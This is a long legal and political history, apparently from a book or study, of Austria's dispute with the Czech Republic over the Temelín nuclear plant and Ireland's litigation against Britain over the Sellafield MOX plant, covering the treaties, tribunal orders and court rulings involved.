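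Austria and the Czech Republic disagreed about what the impact assessment of Temelín should examine. In June 2001, Austria's environment agency sent its government a report on the overall assessment, the *Bericht an die Österreichische Bundesregierung zur Gesamt-UVP Temelin*. Its appendices include two lists of topics for the assessment, an Austrian draft and the Czech commission's list. They also include a study of severe accidents and ways to limit them, calculations for sample accidents, and an economic and ecological comparison of alternatives.

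In July the Czech commission concluded that the plant's effects on the environment were insignificant. This is unsurprising for normal operation, in which a pressurised-water reactor releases very little radioactivity. Austria, however, was worried about a rare accident with a large release. Assessors can judge such an accident too unlikely to count as a significant effect, while a neighbouring state still considers the possible damage too great to accept. The Czech rules for emergency planning, for instance, considered accidents as rare as one in ten million years.

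The finding did not end objections in Austria. That October, the sponsors of a motion in the Lower Austrian provincial parliament (Landtag von Niederösterreich, 2001) complained that the Czechs had never studied the zero option, although the Melk accord required it. They noted that the European Parliament had called for such a study in September by a large majority, and argued that the EU should not rush to close its talks with Prague while so many questions remained open.

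### Twenty-nine concerns

The safety experts met six times between February and May 2001, in Vienna, Řež, Prague and Brussels and at the plant itself. Austria raised 29 concerns, ranging from tornadoes to the steel of the reactor vessel. At the end, the European Commission listed nine as closed, ten as suitable for ordinary bilateral meetings and ten as needing further review by other bodies. It declared that the safety part of the Melk Protocol had been "fully and satisfactorally implemented", meaning that the dialogue had taken place. The Commission acknowledged that it had no mandate to judge whether the plant was safe.

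The exchange worked well on some of the closed issues. Austria feared that gas from three large pipelines 900 metres from the plant could drift into the buildings and explode. The Czechs presented calculations showing that a gas cloud would not reach the site, described the extra valves on the pipelines, and agreed to consider more gas detectors. Austria also worried that the plant held too little emergency cooling water, 500 cubic metres compared with 950 or more in Western plants. The Czechs replied that 500 was only the minimum and that other tanks brought the available total to 936.

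The Austrians could not see the evidence on other points. The companies that had tested Temelín's steam valves regarded the detailed data as their property. An important part of the safety report did not reach Austria until January 2001. When Austria's experts asked to review the operators' emergency procedures, the Czechs answered that Western countries did not usually review one another's, and that outsiders without deep knowledge of the method might misread them. The claim about Western practice was probably true, but the answer left Austria relying on the Czech regulator's assurances.

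Austria also lacked the data it needed to protect its population. To plan evacuations or distribute iodine tablets, a government has to know how much radioactive material an accident might release, how high the plume would rise and when. The Czechs held a detailed workshop on their planning zones, but some Austrian experts found the release figures too imprecise. The Commission thought the two sides could have reached an understanding if the necessary information had been accessible.

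By the end of the process, the Austrian experts had shifted their criticism from the plant to its regulator. In an annex, they complained that the regulator's representative had shown no visible willingness to discuss important concerns openly, and that commissioning had gone ahead with tests and analyses missing. The Commission objected in a footnote that Western countries leave licensing entirely to the national authority. This was a serious difficulty for Austria, because challenging the regulator's judgement, unlike complaining about a particular valve, amounted to claiming a share in the licensing.

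### The steam pipes at 28.8 metres

The dispute over the high-energy pipelines shows how much an exposed state can achieve with a good technical case. Each Temelín reactor heats water under high pressure, which flows through steam generators and boils a separate supply of water. Steam lines carry the steam to the turbine, and feedwater lines return the condensed water. These lines run side by side, 28.8 metres above the ground, for about 20 metres between the containment wall and the main isolation valves.

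If a pipe full of high-pressure steam breaks, the escaping jet can make the loose end lash about, which engineers call pipe whip. The Austrians feared that one broken pipe could break the next, or wreck safety equipment nearby, because no concrete walls separated them. Several simultaneous breaks would let steam escape so fast that the reactor's cooling water would become much colder. Colder, denser water slows neutrons more effectively, which can strengthen the chain reaction, and a sudden chill can crack a pressurised steel vessel. Austria therefore wanted multiple breaks analysed, and then the level housing the pipes rebuilt to make such breaks physically impossible.

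The Czech side answered that the first break was extremely unlikely. Calculations based largely on American practice showed low stresses along the pipes, so Czech engineers assumed breaks only at certain welds, where they had installed restraints to hold the pipes. Inspections in January 2001 had confirmed the quality of the equipment. The engineers had also calculated how long corrosion and erosion would take to thin the pipe walls dangerously, and timed later inspections accordingly.

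Austria replied that the inspections did not support so much confidence. Technicians had examined the circumferential welds of the steam lines only by X-ray, without ultrasound. After welding the whip restraints to the pipes, they had not examined those welds, and a later in-service inspection had covered only one of the 16 fixings. If one of these welds was cracked, the restraint might fail to hold the pipe when it broke.

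The European Commission accepted that the Czechs still had to demonstrate the full safety case for multiple pipe breaks. The Czechs promised further analysis, ultrasonic testing by qualified methods, and a formal justification for treating a break as practically excluded, but they did not agree to build walls or move pipes. Meanwhile, a working party of EU member states had made only one top-priority recommendation on Temelín, which was that the Czechs show that their protection against pipe breaks met requirements "widely applied within the EU".

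That wording left the choice of remedy to the Czechs. The Czech nuclear regulator, SUJB, replied that the operator was ready to act, "if necessary", on the results of the regulator's review of the recommendations, and that it had asked the IAEA to send a review mission in November. Austria had persuaded the EU that the problem was real, but not that Austria's solution was necessary. The pipes became the first item in the agreement the two governments made that November.

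### The Brussels agreement

Schüssel and Zeman met again in Brussels on 29 November 2001, with Verheugen mediating, and signed the "Conclusions of the Melk Process and Follow-up". Annex I of this Brussels agreement set seven safety goals the Czechs were to meet as a condition of commercial operation. The table compares them with the positions the European Commission had recorded in July.

| Safety goal | Austria's concern | Czech answer |
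|---|---|---|
| High-energy pipelines | One broken pipe could break others | Low stresses, restraints and inspection make this extremely unlikely |
| Steam safety and relief valves | A valve could stick open when water mixed with the steam | Tests of similar valves cover this case |
| Reactor pressure vessel | Nickel-rich steel might become too brittle to survive sudden cooling | Cautious operating limits suffice for at least five years; a full analysis would follow |
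| Inspection of the primary circuit | Ultrasonic methods might miss cracks at right angles to the surface | Manufacturing tests exclude such cracks; better methods were on the way |
| Qualification of safety equipment | No complete proof that equipment would work during an accident | Tests were complete, but some documents needed updating |
| Earthquakes at the site | Two large faults pass within 5 and 13 km | The faults are inactive |
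| Severe accidents | Hydrogen, molten fuel or rising pressure could breach the containment | Hydrogen might burn locally but would not detonate |

Among the seven demands, this counts as a set of safety commitments, which went well beyond the information and consultation that international law already gave Austria. The two sides also drew up a "roadmap" of expert meetings to monitor the work. But the goals were more often results to reach or subjects to resolve than particular equipment to install. Czech and Austrian engineers could therefore inspect the same pipes afterwards and disagree about whether the Czechs had kept their commitments.

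Austria in return let the talks on the energy chapter proceed, and the negotiators provisionally closed it in December. This angered the Freedom Party, the junior partner in Schüssel's coalition, which wanted to block Czech membership unless Temelín shut down. Its petition for a veto collected about 915,000 signatures in January 2002, more than 15 per cent of the electorate, but Schüssel did not change his position. The EU obtained closure dates from Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria for older Soviet-designed reactors, but it never asked the Czechs to close Temelín.

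### No court for the agreement

Austria would lose its leverage once the Czech Republic joined the EU, so it tried to secure the promises beforehand. It wanted them in a protocol to the Czech Republic's EU accession treaty. The protocol would have been part of EU law, so the Commission or Austria could have taken the Czech Republic to the European Court of Justice over a breach.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Temelin control attempt rejected* reports that the EU refused the protocol, and that the accession documents contain only a joint declaration that the two countries intend to abide by their agreements. The magazine attributes the refusal to the EU as a whole, but a protocol needed the consent of all fifteen members, eight of which had working reactors. Those eight had a reason to refuse, since a protocol would have let the EU's court rule on the safety of one named plant at a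 neighbour's request. The Czech side was pleased. A source in Prague told the magazine that Czech safety officials expected no further negotiations about the plant's safety, only a restatement of the roadmap.

The Brussels agreement has no clause on settling disputes. Austria had accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but the Czech Republic had not. The Early Notification Convention allows Austria to go to that court only over a failure to report an accident.

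The agreement's status as a treaty was also disputed. The Czech Government's 2007 statement, *The Government has not terminated the Melk Process*, says that the process "is not a treaty under international law" and that nobody could therefore terminate it. The statement was meant to reassure Austria that co-operation would continue. But if the Czech Republic had made only political promises, Austria could not claim that breaking them was unlawful.

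Other documents favour the Austrian reading. Austria published the Brussels text in the part of its official gazette reserved for treaties. The 2003 joint declaration refers to the "bilateral obligations" of Austria and the Czech Republic. The two governments later agreed on a protocol to amend a 1989 nuclear information agreement, and in it they called the Brussels text an "Agreement" that they wished to implement further. A document's title does not decide whether it is a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain as a binding treaty because they recorded commitments that both governments had accepted.

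The Brussels agreement was probably binding, at least in the parts that set out definite commitments. But this did not help Austria, because no court could hear the case.

### Two views of compliance, 2002–2008

The Brussels agreement had made commercial operation the deadline for the seven goals, but the two governments disagreed about when that deadline fell. According to the IAEA's reactor database, the two reactors entered commercial operation in June 2002 and April 2003, while expert meetings on the goals were still going on. The Czechs could argue that the plant remained in trial operation under their own law, because the building authorities did not give it final approval until November 2006.

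The final approval revived the quarrel because Austrian politicians regarded it as a breach. Their experts did not accept that the Czechs had met all the goals. In December 2006 the lower house of the Austrian parliament called on the government to take legal action under international law, and protesters returned to the border crossings. The government did not bring a case, and it is hard to see which court could have heard one.

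The Czech government considered that it had done what it promised. By its own account, on 25 April 2007 it took note of a report on how the country had fulfilled its Melk obligations in 2006 and dissolved the commission that had assessed the plant's environmental effects. Austrians saw this as an attempt to end the Melk process. The Czech government replied that closing a domestic commission did not affect co-operation between the two countries' ministries.

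By then the two prime ministers had agreed to hand the dispute to a joint commission of members from both parliaments. The commission could question experts from both sides but could not order changes to the plant. When it finished its work in 2008, the Austrian members still considered some safety questions open, while the Czech members regarded the commitments as fulfilled.

Austria's difficulty was partly timing. Until the Czech Republic joined the EU on 1 May 2004, Austria could respond to a disappointing test result by slowing the accession talks, but afterwards it could only complain. It might have insisted that the work be finished before accession instead of accepting promises, but that would have delayed enlargement for every member and candidate over pipes that most other governments considered a matter for the Czech regulator.

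### Upper Austria's lawsuit against ČEZ

In 2001 the province of Upper Austria sued ČEZ in a civil court in Linz, as the owner of farmland with an agricultural school some 60 kilometres from Temelín. Austria's civil code lets landowners stop a neighbour's harmful emissions when they exceed what is normal for the area. Upper Austria argued that this rule covered radiation from the plant, or the risk of it after an accident. The suit avoided the problem of state consent, because a company can be sued in an ordinary court without its consent.

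The first question was whether an Austrian court could hear the case. European rules gave exclusive jurisdiction over rights in land to the courts of the country where the land lies, and Austria's supreme court asked the European Court of Justice whether this covered a suit to stop radiation. In May 2006, in case C-343/04, the Court ruled that it did not, because the suit concerned a nuisance rather than ownership of the land, and a judge would have to examine facts in both Austria and the Czech Republic. The case still continued in Linz under Austria's own rules of jurisdiction, which could apply because ČEZ was outside the EU when the suit began.

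In its second question, the court in Linz asked whether EU law allowed Austrian courts to treat ČEZ's Czech licence differently from an Austrian one. Under Austrian law, a landowner can claim damages for emissions from an industrial plant that the authorities have approved, but cannot stop them. Austrian courts applied this rule only to plants with an Austrian permit, so a landowner could still seek an injunction against a plant with a Czech one.

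In October 2009, in case C-115/08, the European Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not deny Temelín the protection from injunctions that the Austrian civil code gave to plants licensed in Austria. The Court relied on the Euratom Treaty, which governs nuclear energy in the EU, and on the ban on discrimination by nationality. Austria defended the distinction as a way to protect life, health and property. The Court answered that Euratom already had rules on radiation protection and a system for monitoring them, and that the Czech authorities had licensed the plant within that framework. Austrian courts therefore had to treat the Czech licence like an Austrian one, by reinterpreting the civil code or, if that was impossible, by setting the rule aside.

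After this ruling, Upper Austria could get an order against Temelín only if it could have got the same order against a licensed plant in Linz. It could still claim damages, but these are of little use for preventing an accident. The principle resembles the one in the Swiss shooting-range case that the Trail Smelter award drew on, in which Aargau owed its neighbour the same protection as its own residents and no more. Here equal treatment protected the foreign operator. Austria had used the Czech Republic's entry into the EU as leverage over Temelín, but Czech membership later gave ČEZ a defence.

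### New reactors and the arrangement in 2025–2026

The Brussels agreement has no expiry date, and neither government has renounced it. Experts from the two countries still meet regularly under the amended agreement of 1989. For new projects, however, Austria relies mostly on its rights to impact assessment under the Espoo Convention and EU law. Unlike the Melk procedure, these rights can be used before construction.

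When ČEZ planned a third and fourth reactor at Temelín, Austria took part in consultations on the project. *KKW Temelin 3 & 4, Konsultationsbericht* (2011), published by Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, records that Austrian experts asked about the economic case, the design, accident safety and the combined effects of old and new reactors. It ends with a list of final demands. The assessment procedure ended in January 2013 with the Czech Environment Ministry's formal opinion on the project, *UVP-Standpunkt* (2013). Years of Austrian objections had not stopped the project, but ČEZ abandoned the tender in 2014, halting it at least for the time being, because electricity prices had fallen and the Czech government would not guarantee the company's income.

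Austria has since stayed more watchful than the Czech Republic's other neighbours. In 2023, when ČEZ proposed a larger store for Temelín's spent fuel, the Czech Environment Ministry informed all the neighbouring states, but only Austria asked for a cross-border assessment. Austria's experts delivered their final comments in 2025 (Becker, Decker and Mraz, *Erweiterung Zwischenlager Temelín*).

The next reactor at Temelín may be a small modular one, a low-power design that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. An engineering firm in Brno prepared the project's formal notification, *Neue SMR-Kernkraftanlage am Standort Temelín* (Mynář, 2024). In July 2025 the Czech Environment Ministry announced the end of the scoping phase in its *Mitteilung über den Abschluss des Feststellungsverfahrens* (2025). Scoping sets the questions that the full study must answer, which Austria and the Czech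 commission had disputed in 2001. This time Austria could comment before construction began.

The Czechs are also going ahead with large reactors. In June 2025 they signed a contract with a South Korean company for two units at Dukovany, which is closer to Austria than Temelín is, with an option for two more at Temelín. The Austrian Parliament's *40 Jahre nach Tschernobyl* (2026), a briefing for the anniversary of the Chernobyl accident, still stresses that nuclear risks cross borders, but it also notes that rising energy demand and climate policy have revived interest in nuclear power. Austria has meanwhile gone to the EU's courts to challenge state aid for other countries' reactors. It can insist on answers to its comments in the assessments at Temelín, but the Czech government still decides whether to build.

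## Ireland's attempt to stop the Sellafield MOX plant, 1993–2001

Ireland had little to bargain with in its dispute over Britain's MOX plant at Sellafield, because both countries had belonged to the European Community, later the EU, since 1973. But unlike Austria, which could bargain with the Czech Republic over Temelín but had no court to hear its complaint, Ireland could go to court under UNCLOS, the law of the sea convention. Ireland had joined the convention in 1996 and Britain in 1997. In November 2001 Ireland used it to seek an order stopping the plant before it started up.

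### The plant and the Irish Sea

Sellafield is on the coast of Cumbria, in north-west England. In its request to the court, Ireland (2001) said the site was 112 miles from the nearest Irish coast and that Irish boats could fish within six miles of it. Sellafield had discharged radioactive waste into the Irish Sea since the 1950s, most heavily in the 1970s. A study for the European Parliament estimated that between 250 and 500 kilograms of plutonium from Sellafield had settled in the seabed. Ireland relied on this study, but the foreign secretary confirmed in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, that Britain had referred the judges to criticisms of the study's objectivity.

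British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the state-owned company that ran most of Sellafield, already made up to eight tonnes of MOX fuel a year in a demonstration facility. The new plant could make 120 tonnes a year. No British reactor used MOX, so BNFL would export all of it. *Lessons from the Protracted Mox Plant Dispute* (Tanaka, 2004) lists contracts with utilities in Germany, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland.

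The manufacturing process was dry, so the plant's liquid waste would come mainly from washing floors and finished fuel assemblies. In its written response, the United Kingdom (2001) gave BNFL's estimate of the dose the most exposed people would get from a year's discharges, which equalled the dose from two seconds in an airliner at cruising altitude, or nine seconds in Cornwall, where the granite is slightly radioactive. According to ITLOS's transcript of the hearing, Britain's attorney general quoted the Environment Agency's estimate that the dose would be less than a millionth of natural background radiation. Ireland's request contained no competing figure for the MOX plant.

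Ireland worried more about the reprocessing the MOX plant would support. THORP, the neighbouring plant that reprocessed most foreign fuel, returned plutonium to its customers, who increasingly wanted it as MOX. The British government's own consultants thought that without the MOX plant, these customers would have little reason to sign new reprocessing contracts. By Tanaka's figures, THORP's liquid discharges gave a dose more than 600,000 times as large as the MOX plant's. Norway objected on the same ground, because currents carried Sellafield's waste into its waters.

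Ireland's other concern was shipping, because used fuel arrived at Sellafield mostly by sea and MOX would leave the same way. Ireland calculated that the roughly 45 tonnes of plutonium from past Japanese contracts would make 900 tonnes of MOX and require at least 60 voyages. It feared that a fierce fire on board could release plutonium particles small enough to inhale, or that terrorists could attack a ship. Britain expected about 15 flasks (heavy transport containers) to go to the Far East each year, several to a ship. It also said that the plutonium would have to be transported even without the plant, and that ceramic MOX pellets were safer to ship than plutonium powder.

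BNFL's record made its assurances harder to accept. In 1999 it emerged that workers at its demonstration facility had copied old measurements of fuel pellets instead of taking new ones. British inspectors concluded that this could not have happened with "a proper safety culture", and Japan suspended imports of the fuel.

### Ireland's requests, 1993–2001

BNFL applied for planning permission in October 1992 without an environmental assessment, saying the plant would have no significant effects. In July 1993 Ireland wrote to the British government that European and British law required one. BNFL produced an Environmental Statement that October, which it presented as voluntary.

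The statement estimated doses to the most exposed people in Britain. But according to Tanaka, it had no section on the Irish Sea, left out the discharges from reprocessing the plutonium at THORP, and covered transport by road and rail but not by sea. Ireland sent its objections to the local council in 1994. The council got more information from BNFL and passed it on, but Ireland found it inadequate. BNFL had finished the building by 1996.

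Britain's best independent evidence came from the European Commission, which concluded in 1997 that the plant's normal discharges would have a negligible effect on health in Ireland and that an accident of the size it considered would not affect health there significantly. Two Irish experts sat on the panel that advised the Commission. However, the Irish government could not see the data Britain had submitted, and the Commission did not assess sea transport or extra reprocessing. Also in 1997, a British minister refused permission for an underground waste laboratory near Sellafield and accepted that the Irish people had a "legitimate interest" in any waste repository near the Irish Sea coast.

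European law required Britain to show, before the plant could operate, that its benefits outweighed any harm to health. The government held five rounds of public consultation between 1997 and 2001, based on consultants' reports from which it had removed production volumes, prices and the number of shipments. Ireland repeatedly asked for the full text. By its own account, it wrote in July 1999, sent a reminder in November and was refused in December on grounds of commercial confidentiality. Ireland then asked for a new environmental assessment that took account of UNCLOS. Eleven weeks later, a British minister replied that he could not address its points in detail before the final decision.

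Britain answered some of Ireland's letters, and Ireland took part in the consultations and received data on the plant's discharges. But Ireland never got a full answer on how much fuel the plant would make or how many ships would carry it. In June 2001 it began a separate arbitration under the OSPAR Convention, a treaty on the north-east Atlantic, to obtain this information. It asked Britain not to authorise the plant in the meantime, but Britain declined on 13 September.

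On 3 October 2001, British ministers decided that the plant was economically justified. They forecast an operating profit of about £200 million over its lifetime, but the plant's later failure showed that this was far too optimistic. The forecast excluded the roughly £470 million that BNFL had already spent on construction. Excluding past spending is a sound way to decide whether to run a finished factory, but it made approval more likely because BNFL had built the plant first.

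The decision came three weeks after the September 11 attacks. Other governments had tightened security at nuclear sites, and the head of the IAEA had called the security of nuclear material "a legitimate concern of all States". Ireland complained that Britain had not told it, even in confidence, whether anyone had assessed the risk of an attack on the plant or its ships. Britain replied that it had reviewed its precautions since the attacks but could not responsibly disclose them.

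On 16 October Ireland demanded that Britain suspend the authorisation. Britain offered to exchange views, but Ireland saw no use in talks unless Britain was willing to suspend the plant, and Britain refused. Ireland began arbitration under UNCLOS on 25 October.

### Three claims under UNCLOS

Ireland grouped its claims under the duties to prevent pollution, to assess it in advance and to cooperate with neighbours. Under the first, it argued that Britain had failed to protect the Irish Sea from the plant's planned discharges, from accidents and from terrorist attacks. It cited a 1998 declaration in which the OSPAR states, including Britain, promised to reduce discharges until the concentrations they added to the sea were "close to zero" by 2020. Ireland read this as a presumption against any new source of discharges. But the states had also agreed to take technical feasibility and legitimate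 uses of the sea into account, and the MOX plant's own discharges were arguably close to zero already.

Ireland based its claim about assessment on Article 206 of UNCLOS, which requires a state to study a planned activity's effects, as far as practicable, when it has "reasonable grounds for believing" that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant harm to the sea. Ireland argued that the 1993 statement was incomplete and out of date. It cited a 1997 judgment about a dam on the Danube, in which the International Court of Justice held that states must evaluate environmental risks by current standards. Britain answered that the discharges were too small to give reasonable grounds for concern, and that BNFL had done an assessment anyway. This was a good answer about the discharges, but it did not address the voyages, which nobody had assessed as far as Ireland knew.

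Ireland's third claim was that Britain had not cooperated. UNCLOS calls for cooperation between states around a semi-enclosed sea, and Ireland argued that Britain therefore had to notify it of plans, answer its questions and consider its interests. Ireland's long record of correspondence made this its best-documented claim. To show that the duty was more than a formality, Ireland quoted the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957, about a French plan to divert water that flowed into Spain. The arbitrators had held that France must give reasonable consideration to Spain's interests but could then prefer its own scheme, which supports a neighbour's right to be heard but counts against a right of veto.

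Ireland asked the arbitrators to bar the plant from operating until Britain had made a proper assessment, agreed a joint plan against terrorist attacks, and shown that the plant would not deliberately discharge any radioactive material into the Irish Sea. The last condition would probably have kept the plant closed, because even the water from washing its floors would contain some radioactivity.

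### The request for a halt

UNCLOS lets states choose a court for their disputes. Britain had chosen the International Court of Justice and Ireland had chosen none, so the case went by default to a tribunal of five arbitrators under Annex VII of the convention. Appointing them could take until early February 2002, but BNFL planned to start full plutonium commissioning on about 20 December 2001, when it would open the first can of plutonium in the plant.

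For such gaps, UNCLOS allows the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a permanent court in Hamburg, to order provisional measures. On 9 November Ireland asked it to order Britain to:

1. suspend the plant's authorisation at once, or otherwise prevent it from operating
2. stop all movements of radioactive material connected with the plant into or out of British waters
3. take no action that might aggravate or extend the dispute or make it harder to solve
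4. take no action that might prejudice Ireland's rights under a final decision

Ireland's first two requests would have temporarily stopped the project. The last two are common requests, and Ireland promised to observe them too. Britain objected that suspension would threaten the plant's future and 480 jobs. Keeping the plant idle but ready would cost £385,000 a week.

### The order of 3 December 2001

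Twenty-one judges heard the two governments on 19 and 20 November. In their order, ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001), they first considered whether the Annex VII tribunal would have jurisdiction prima facie (on a first look). Britain argued that Ireland's complaints really concerned OSPAR and European law, which had their own courts. The judges answered that similar duties in different treaties are separate, and that this dispute was about UNCLOS. The European Court of Justice later ruled against Ireland on the use of European law. Britain also argued that Ireland had refused the exchange of views that UNCLOS requires before a state sues. The judges held that a state may stop talking once it concludes that agreement is no longer possible.

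To decide whether the case was urgent, the judges asked whether anyone was likely to prejudice a party's rights or seriously harm the sea before the arbitrators took office. ITLOS was covering only that period. Once in place, the arbitral tribunal could order its own measures to protect rights until its final decision, which might be years away. Britain put the latest date for the appointments at 6 February, so Ireland had to show that such harm was likely within about seven weeks of start-up. This test is difficult for a state that fears a rare disaster, because a plant can be too dangerous to run for decades and still be very unlikely to have an accident in any particular seven weeks.

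Ireland tried to meet the test by arguing that starting the plant was nearly irreversible. It said that once plutonium had contaminated the equipment, BNFL could not undo this simply by stopping the supply. The company's lawyers had written in October that opening the can would "very significantly" increase the cost and complexity of reversing course. Ireland added that no one could recover radioactive material from the sea, and that Britain could not fulfil a duty to assess the plant before start-up once it had started.

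Britain replied that a company can decommission a contaminated plant, and that BNFL, not Ireland, would bear the expense. It described the risk of pollution as "infinitesimally small". It also promised that commissioning would cause no additional shipments by sea to or from Sellafield. Before October 2002, it said, there would be no exports of MOX fuel from the plant and no imports of used fuel for THORP under contracts for conversion to MOX.

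The judges placed these assurances on record, which largely removed the need to rule on transport in the meantime. However, the wording did not clearly cover every shipment. In September 2002 a ship brought the fuel with falsified records back from Japan. Ireland considered this a breach, but Tanaka points out that the cargo was neither an export of MOX nor an import of used fuel.

ITLOS refused to order the halt, explaining in a single sentence that the urgency of the situation did not require the measures Ireland had requested in the short period before the arbitral tribunal was formed. The judges summarised the arguments on irreversibility but did not rule on them. The refusal therefore does not establish that the plant was safe or that Britain had met its obligations.

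UNCLOS tribunals may order measures that nobody requested, and the judges did so here. They called the duty to cooperate a "fundamental principle" in preventing marine pollution, under both the convention and general international law. They then unanimously ordered the two governments to begin consultations at once in order to:

- exchange further information on what commissioning the plant might mean for the Irish Sea
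- monitor the risks or effects of its operation for the Irish Sea
- devise, as appropriate, measures to prevent pollution from it

Both governments had to report on their compliance by 17 December. The order was binding, but it did not require them to agree on anything before BNFL opened the plutonium can. Ireland's seven demands had included a halt, but it obtained information and consultation instead. Judge Anderson voted for the order, although he would have preferred to refuse all measures and only encourage further contacts in the reasoning (Anderson 2001). Seven other judges explained in a joint declaration, which Tanaka quotes, that they had seen "almost total lack of agreement on the scientific evidence" and almost no cooperation between the governments.

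### Precaution and the burden of proof

In its most ambitious argument, Ireland claimed that the precautionary principle was binding customary law and reversed the burden of proof, so that Britain had to show the plant would do no harm. Ireland said the judges should take this into account when they assessed urgency. Britain replied that Ireland had offered no evidence of serious harm from this plant, and that precaution did not apply on these facts. The judges did not say whether the principle was binding or which side bore the burden of proof. They wrote only that "prudence and caution" required the two states to cooperate.

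ITLOS had used similar words, with a stronger result, in a 1999 case in which Australia and New Zealand complained that Japan was taking too many southern bluefin tuna under an experimental fishing programme. Scientists disagreed about whether the stock was recovering, but *Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention* notes that the judges prescribed measures and hinted broadly at precaution. They told all three countries to keep to their last agreed catch limits. However, everyone accepted that the tuna stock was severely depleted, and Japan's fishing directly reduced it. Ireland had shown serious past pollution from Sellafield, but not that the new plant would add much to it.

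Several judges in the MOX case wrote separate opinions. Wolfrum (2001) accepted that future harm need not be certain and that "probability is sufficient". He still rejected Ireland's use of precaution, because interim measures should not anticipate the final judgment. He reasoned that if a plausible claim of risk were enough, courts would have to grant such measures almost automatically. This objection is serious because a neighbour can describe a plausible accident at almost any nuclear plant.

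A narrower version of the principle avoids that problem. Tullio Treves, who also wrote a separate opinion in the MOX case, had argued in the tuna case that precaution follows from the purpose of interim measures, which is to keep the facts from changing before the final decision. On this view, Ireland had to prove only that starting the plant would make a later order to close it less effective, not that the plant was dangerous. BNFL's letter about the rising cost of reversal was good evidence of that effect. Based on Britain's own weekly figure, a seven-week delay would have cost about £2.7 million in upkeep, though BNFL also feared losing customers.

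The weakness of this argument is that arbitrators could still have closed a contaminated plant, at BNFL's expense. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah*, Mensah (2001) agreed that Ireland had not shown urgency. He did not consider breaches of the duties to assess and cooperate irreversible, because the arbitrators could still enforce those duties after start-up. His reasoning holds for information, which is useful whenever it arrives, but it is less convincing for an assessment, because a government is less likely to abandon a plant that is already running, as Austria had found at Temelín.

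Alberto Székely, the Mexican lawyer Ireland had appointed to the bench for this case, thought the order inconsistent. In an opinion published by ITLOS, he asked whether Britain could now start the plant and disregard the duty to cooperate, which the tribunal had called fundamental in the same order. He would have put that duty, and the warning not to aggravate the dispute, into the binding part of the order. His criticism is strongest on timing, since consultation before start-up can influence the decision to start. But a duty to consult does not by itself require a state to suspend its project, and the other judges evidently did not want to create such a rule at an interim stage.

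Precaution could therefore have justified a short pause if the judges had given more weight to keeping the arbitrators' options open, but it could hardly have justified the open-ended ban on operating the plant that Ireland ultimately wanted. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which Ireland quoted, applies precaution to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Ireland's most alarming evidence was a finding that a release from Sellafield's tanks of liquid waste could be far worse than Chernobyl, but those tanks would remain whether or not the MOX plant opened. Ireland could have made a better case about added risk if Britain had not withheld facts such as the plant's planned output and number of shipments.

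Two days after the order, Ireland sent Britain 55 questions, most of which repeated earlier ones. Britain later said it had answered them except where the information was confidential, especially for national security reasons. Ireland found the replies vague. Britain filed its compliance report on 17 December, according to Hansard. BNFL began commissioning the plant with plutonium within weeks of the order.

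## Ireland's other cases and the 2004 agreement with Britain, 2001–2011

After the order of December 2001, Ireland still had two cases against Britain. It sought information about the plant under the OSPAR Convention, the treaty on the north-east Atlantic, and lost that case in July 2003. Its main case, under UNCLOS, was before five arbitrators until Ireland withdrew it in February 2007. In 2004 Ireland reached an agreement with Britain that gave it more than any of the tribunals did.

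### The blacked-out reports

Britain had hired consultants twice to test BNFL's business case for the plant, PA Consulting Group in 1997 and Arthur D. Little in 2001. The public versions of both reports left out material. PA had removed anything that might help competitors take BNFL's customers or work out its costs, along with details of where plutonium was and how it would be moved. Ministers restored some of PA's text in 1999, after Ireland and others complained. In 2001 BNFL objected even to the edited version that Arthur D. Little proposed to publish, and ministers decided what to publish.

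Ireland sorted the missing material into 14 categories, including the plant's capacity and the time needed to reach it, the price of the fuel, the number of firm contracts, the number of employees, and the number of shipments and the arrangements for them. Ireland said it needed this information to judge for itself whether the plant's benefits justified its pollution.

Ireland relied on Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention, which is quoted in full in the award (United Nations, *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention*, 2003). The article requires governments to ensure that their authorities answer any reasonable request for information within two months, whoever makes it. The information must concern the state of the sea, activities or measures "adversely affecting or likely to affect" it, or activities or measures introduced under the convention. A government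 may refuse on certain grounds, such as commercial confidentiality, public security or national defence.

Britain answered that Article 9 only required it to set up a domestic procedure for such requests, which it had done. It also argued that the missing figures were about a business rather than the sea, and that it could in any case keep them confidential.

For the hearing in October 2002, the arbitrators let Ireland's independent lawyers read the secret reports in full at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which administered the case. The lawyers had to sign confidentiality undertakings and hand over their notes afterwards to be destroyed. The arbitrators did not give the same access to Gordon MacKerron, the expert who had written Ireland's reports on the plant's economics and was best placed to test the figures.

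### A right to information that did not cover the reports

Ireland appointed Gavan Griffith, an Australian barrister, to the three-member tribunal. Britain appointed Lord Mustill, a retired British judge, and the two appointees chose Michael Reisman, an American law professor, as chairman. The tribunal split two to one on each of the two main questions, and only Mustill was in the majority both times.

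Griffith and Mustill held that Article 9 gives a right to the information itself, which a tribunal can enforce. The convention words some duties more strongly than others, and under Article 9 governments "shall ensure" disclosure. A well-designed procedure is therefore not enough if the authorities wrongly refuse a request. They added that a state is responsible to other states for what its authorities do, even where a treaty leaves the details to national law.

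Reisman thought the convention required governments only to put their authorities under a legal duty to disclose. Anyone who was refused information would then have to challenge the refusal in the national courts. He pointed out that international arbitration could never meet a two-month deadline, and Ireland's case did take two years. But his reading would have left an exposed state dependent on the courts of the state of origin, which international arbitration is supposed to avoid.

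Ireland lost on the second question. The majority, Reisman and Mustill, held that none of the 14 categories could plausibly count as information on the state of the sea. Ireland had argued that the reports were about an activity likely to affect the sea, because without Arthur D. Little's report there would have been no approval and so no discharges. The majority objected that this reasoning would cover anything that helped an activity to happen, however remotely. The drafters had limited the duty to activities with an adverse effect, and the majority found that Ireland had not shown one.

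Ireland also cited the 1998 Aarhus Convention, a European treaty that expressly defines environmental information to include cost-benefit analyses used in environmental decisions. The majority refused to apply the treaty because neither country had ratified it, but they accepted that Ireland might arguably have won under similar wording.

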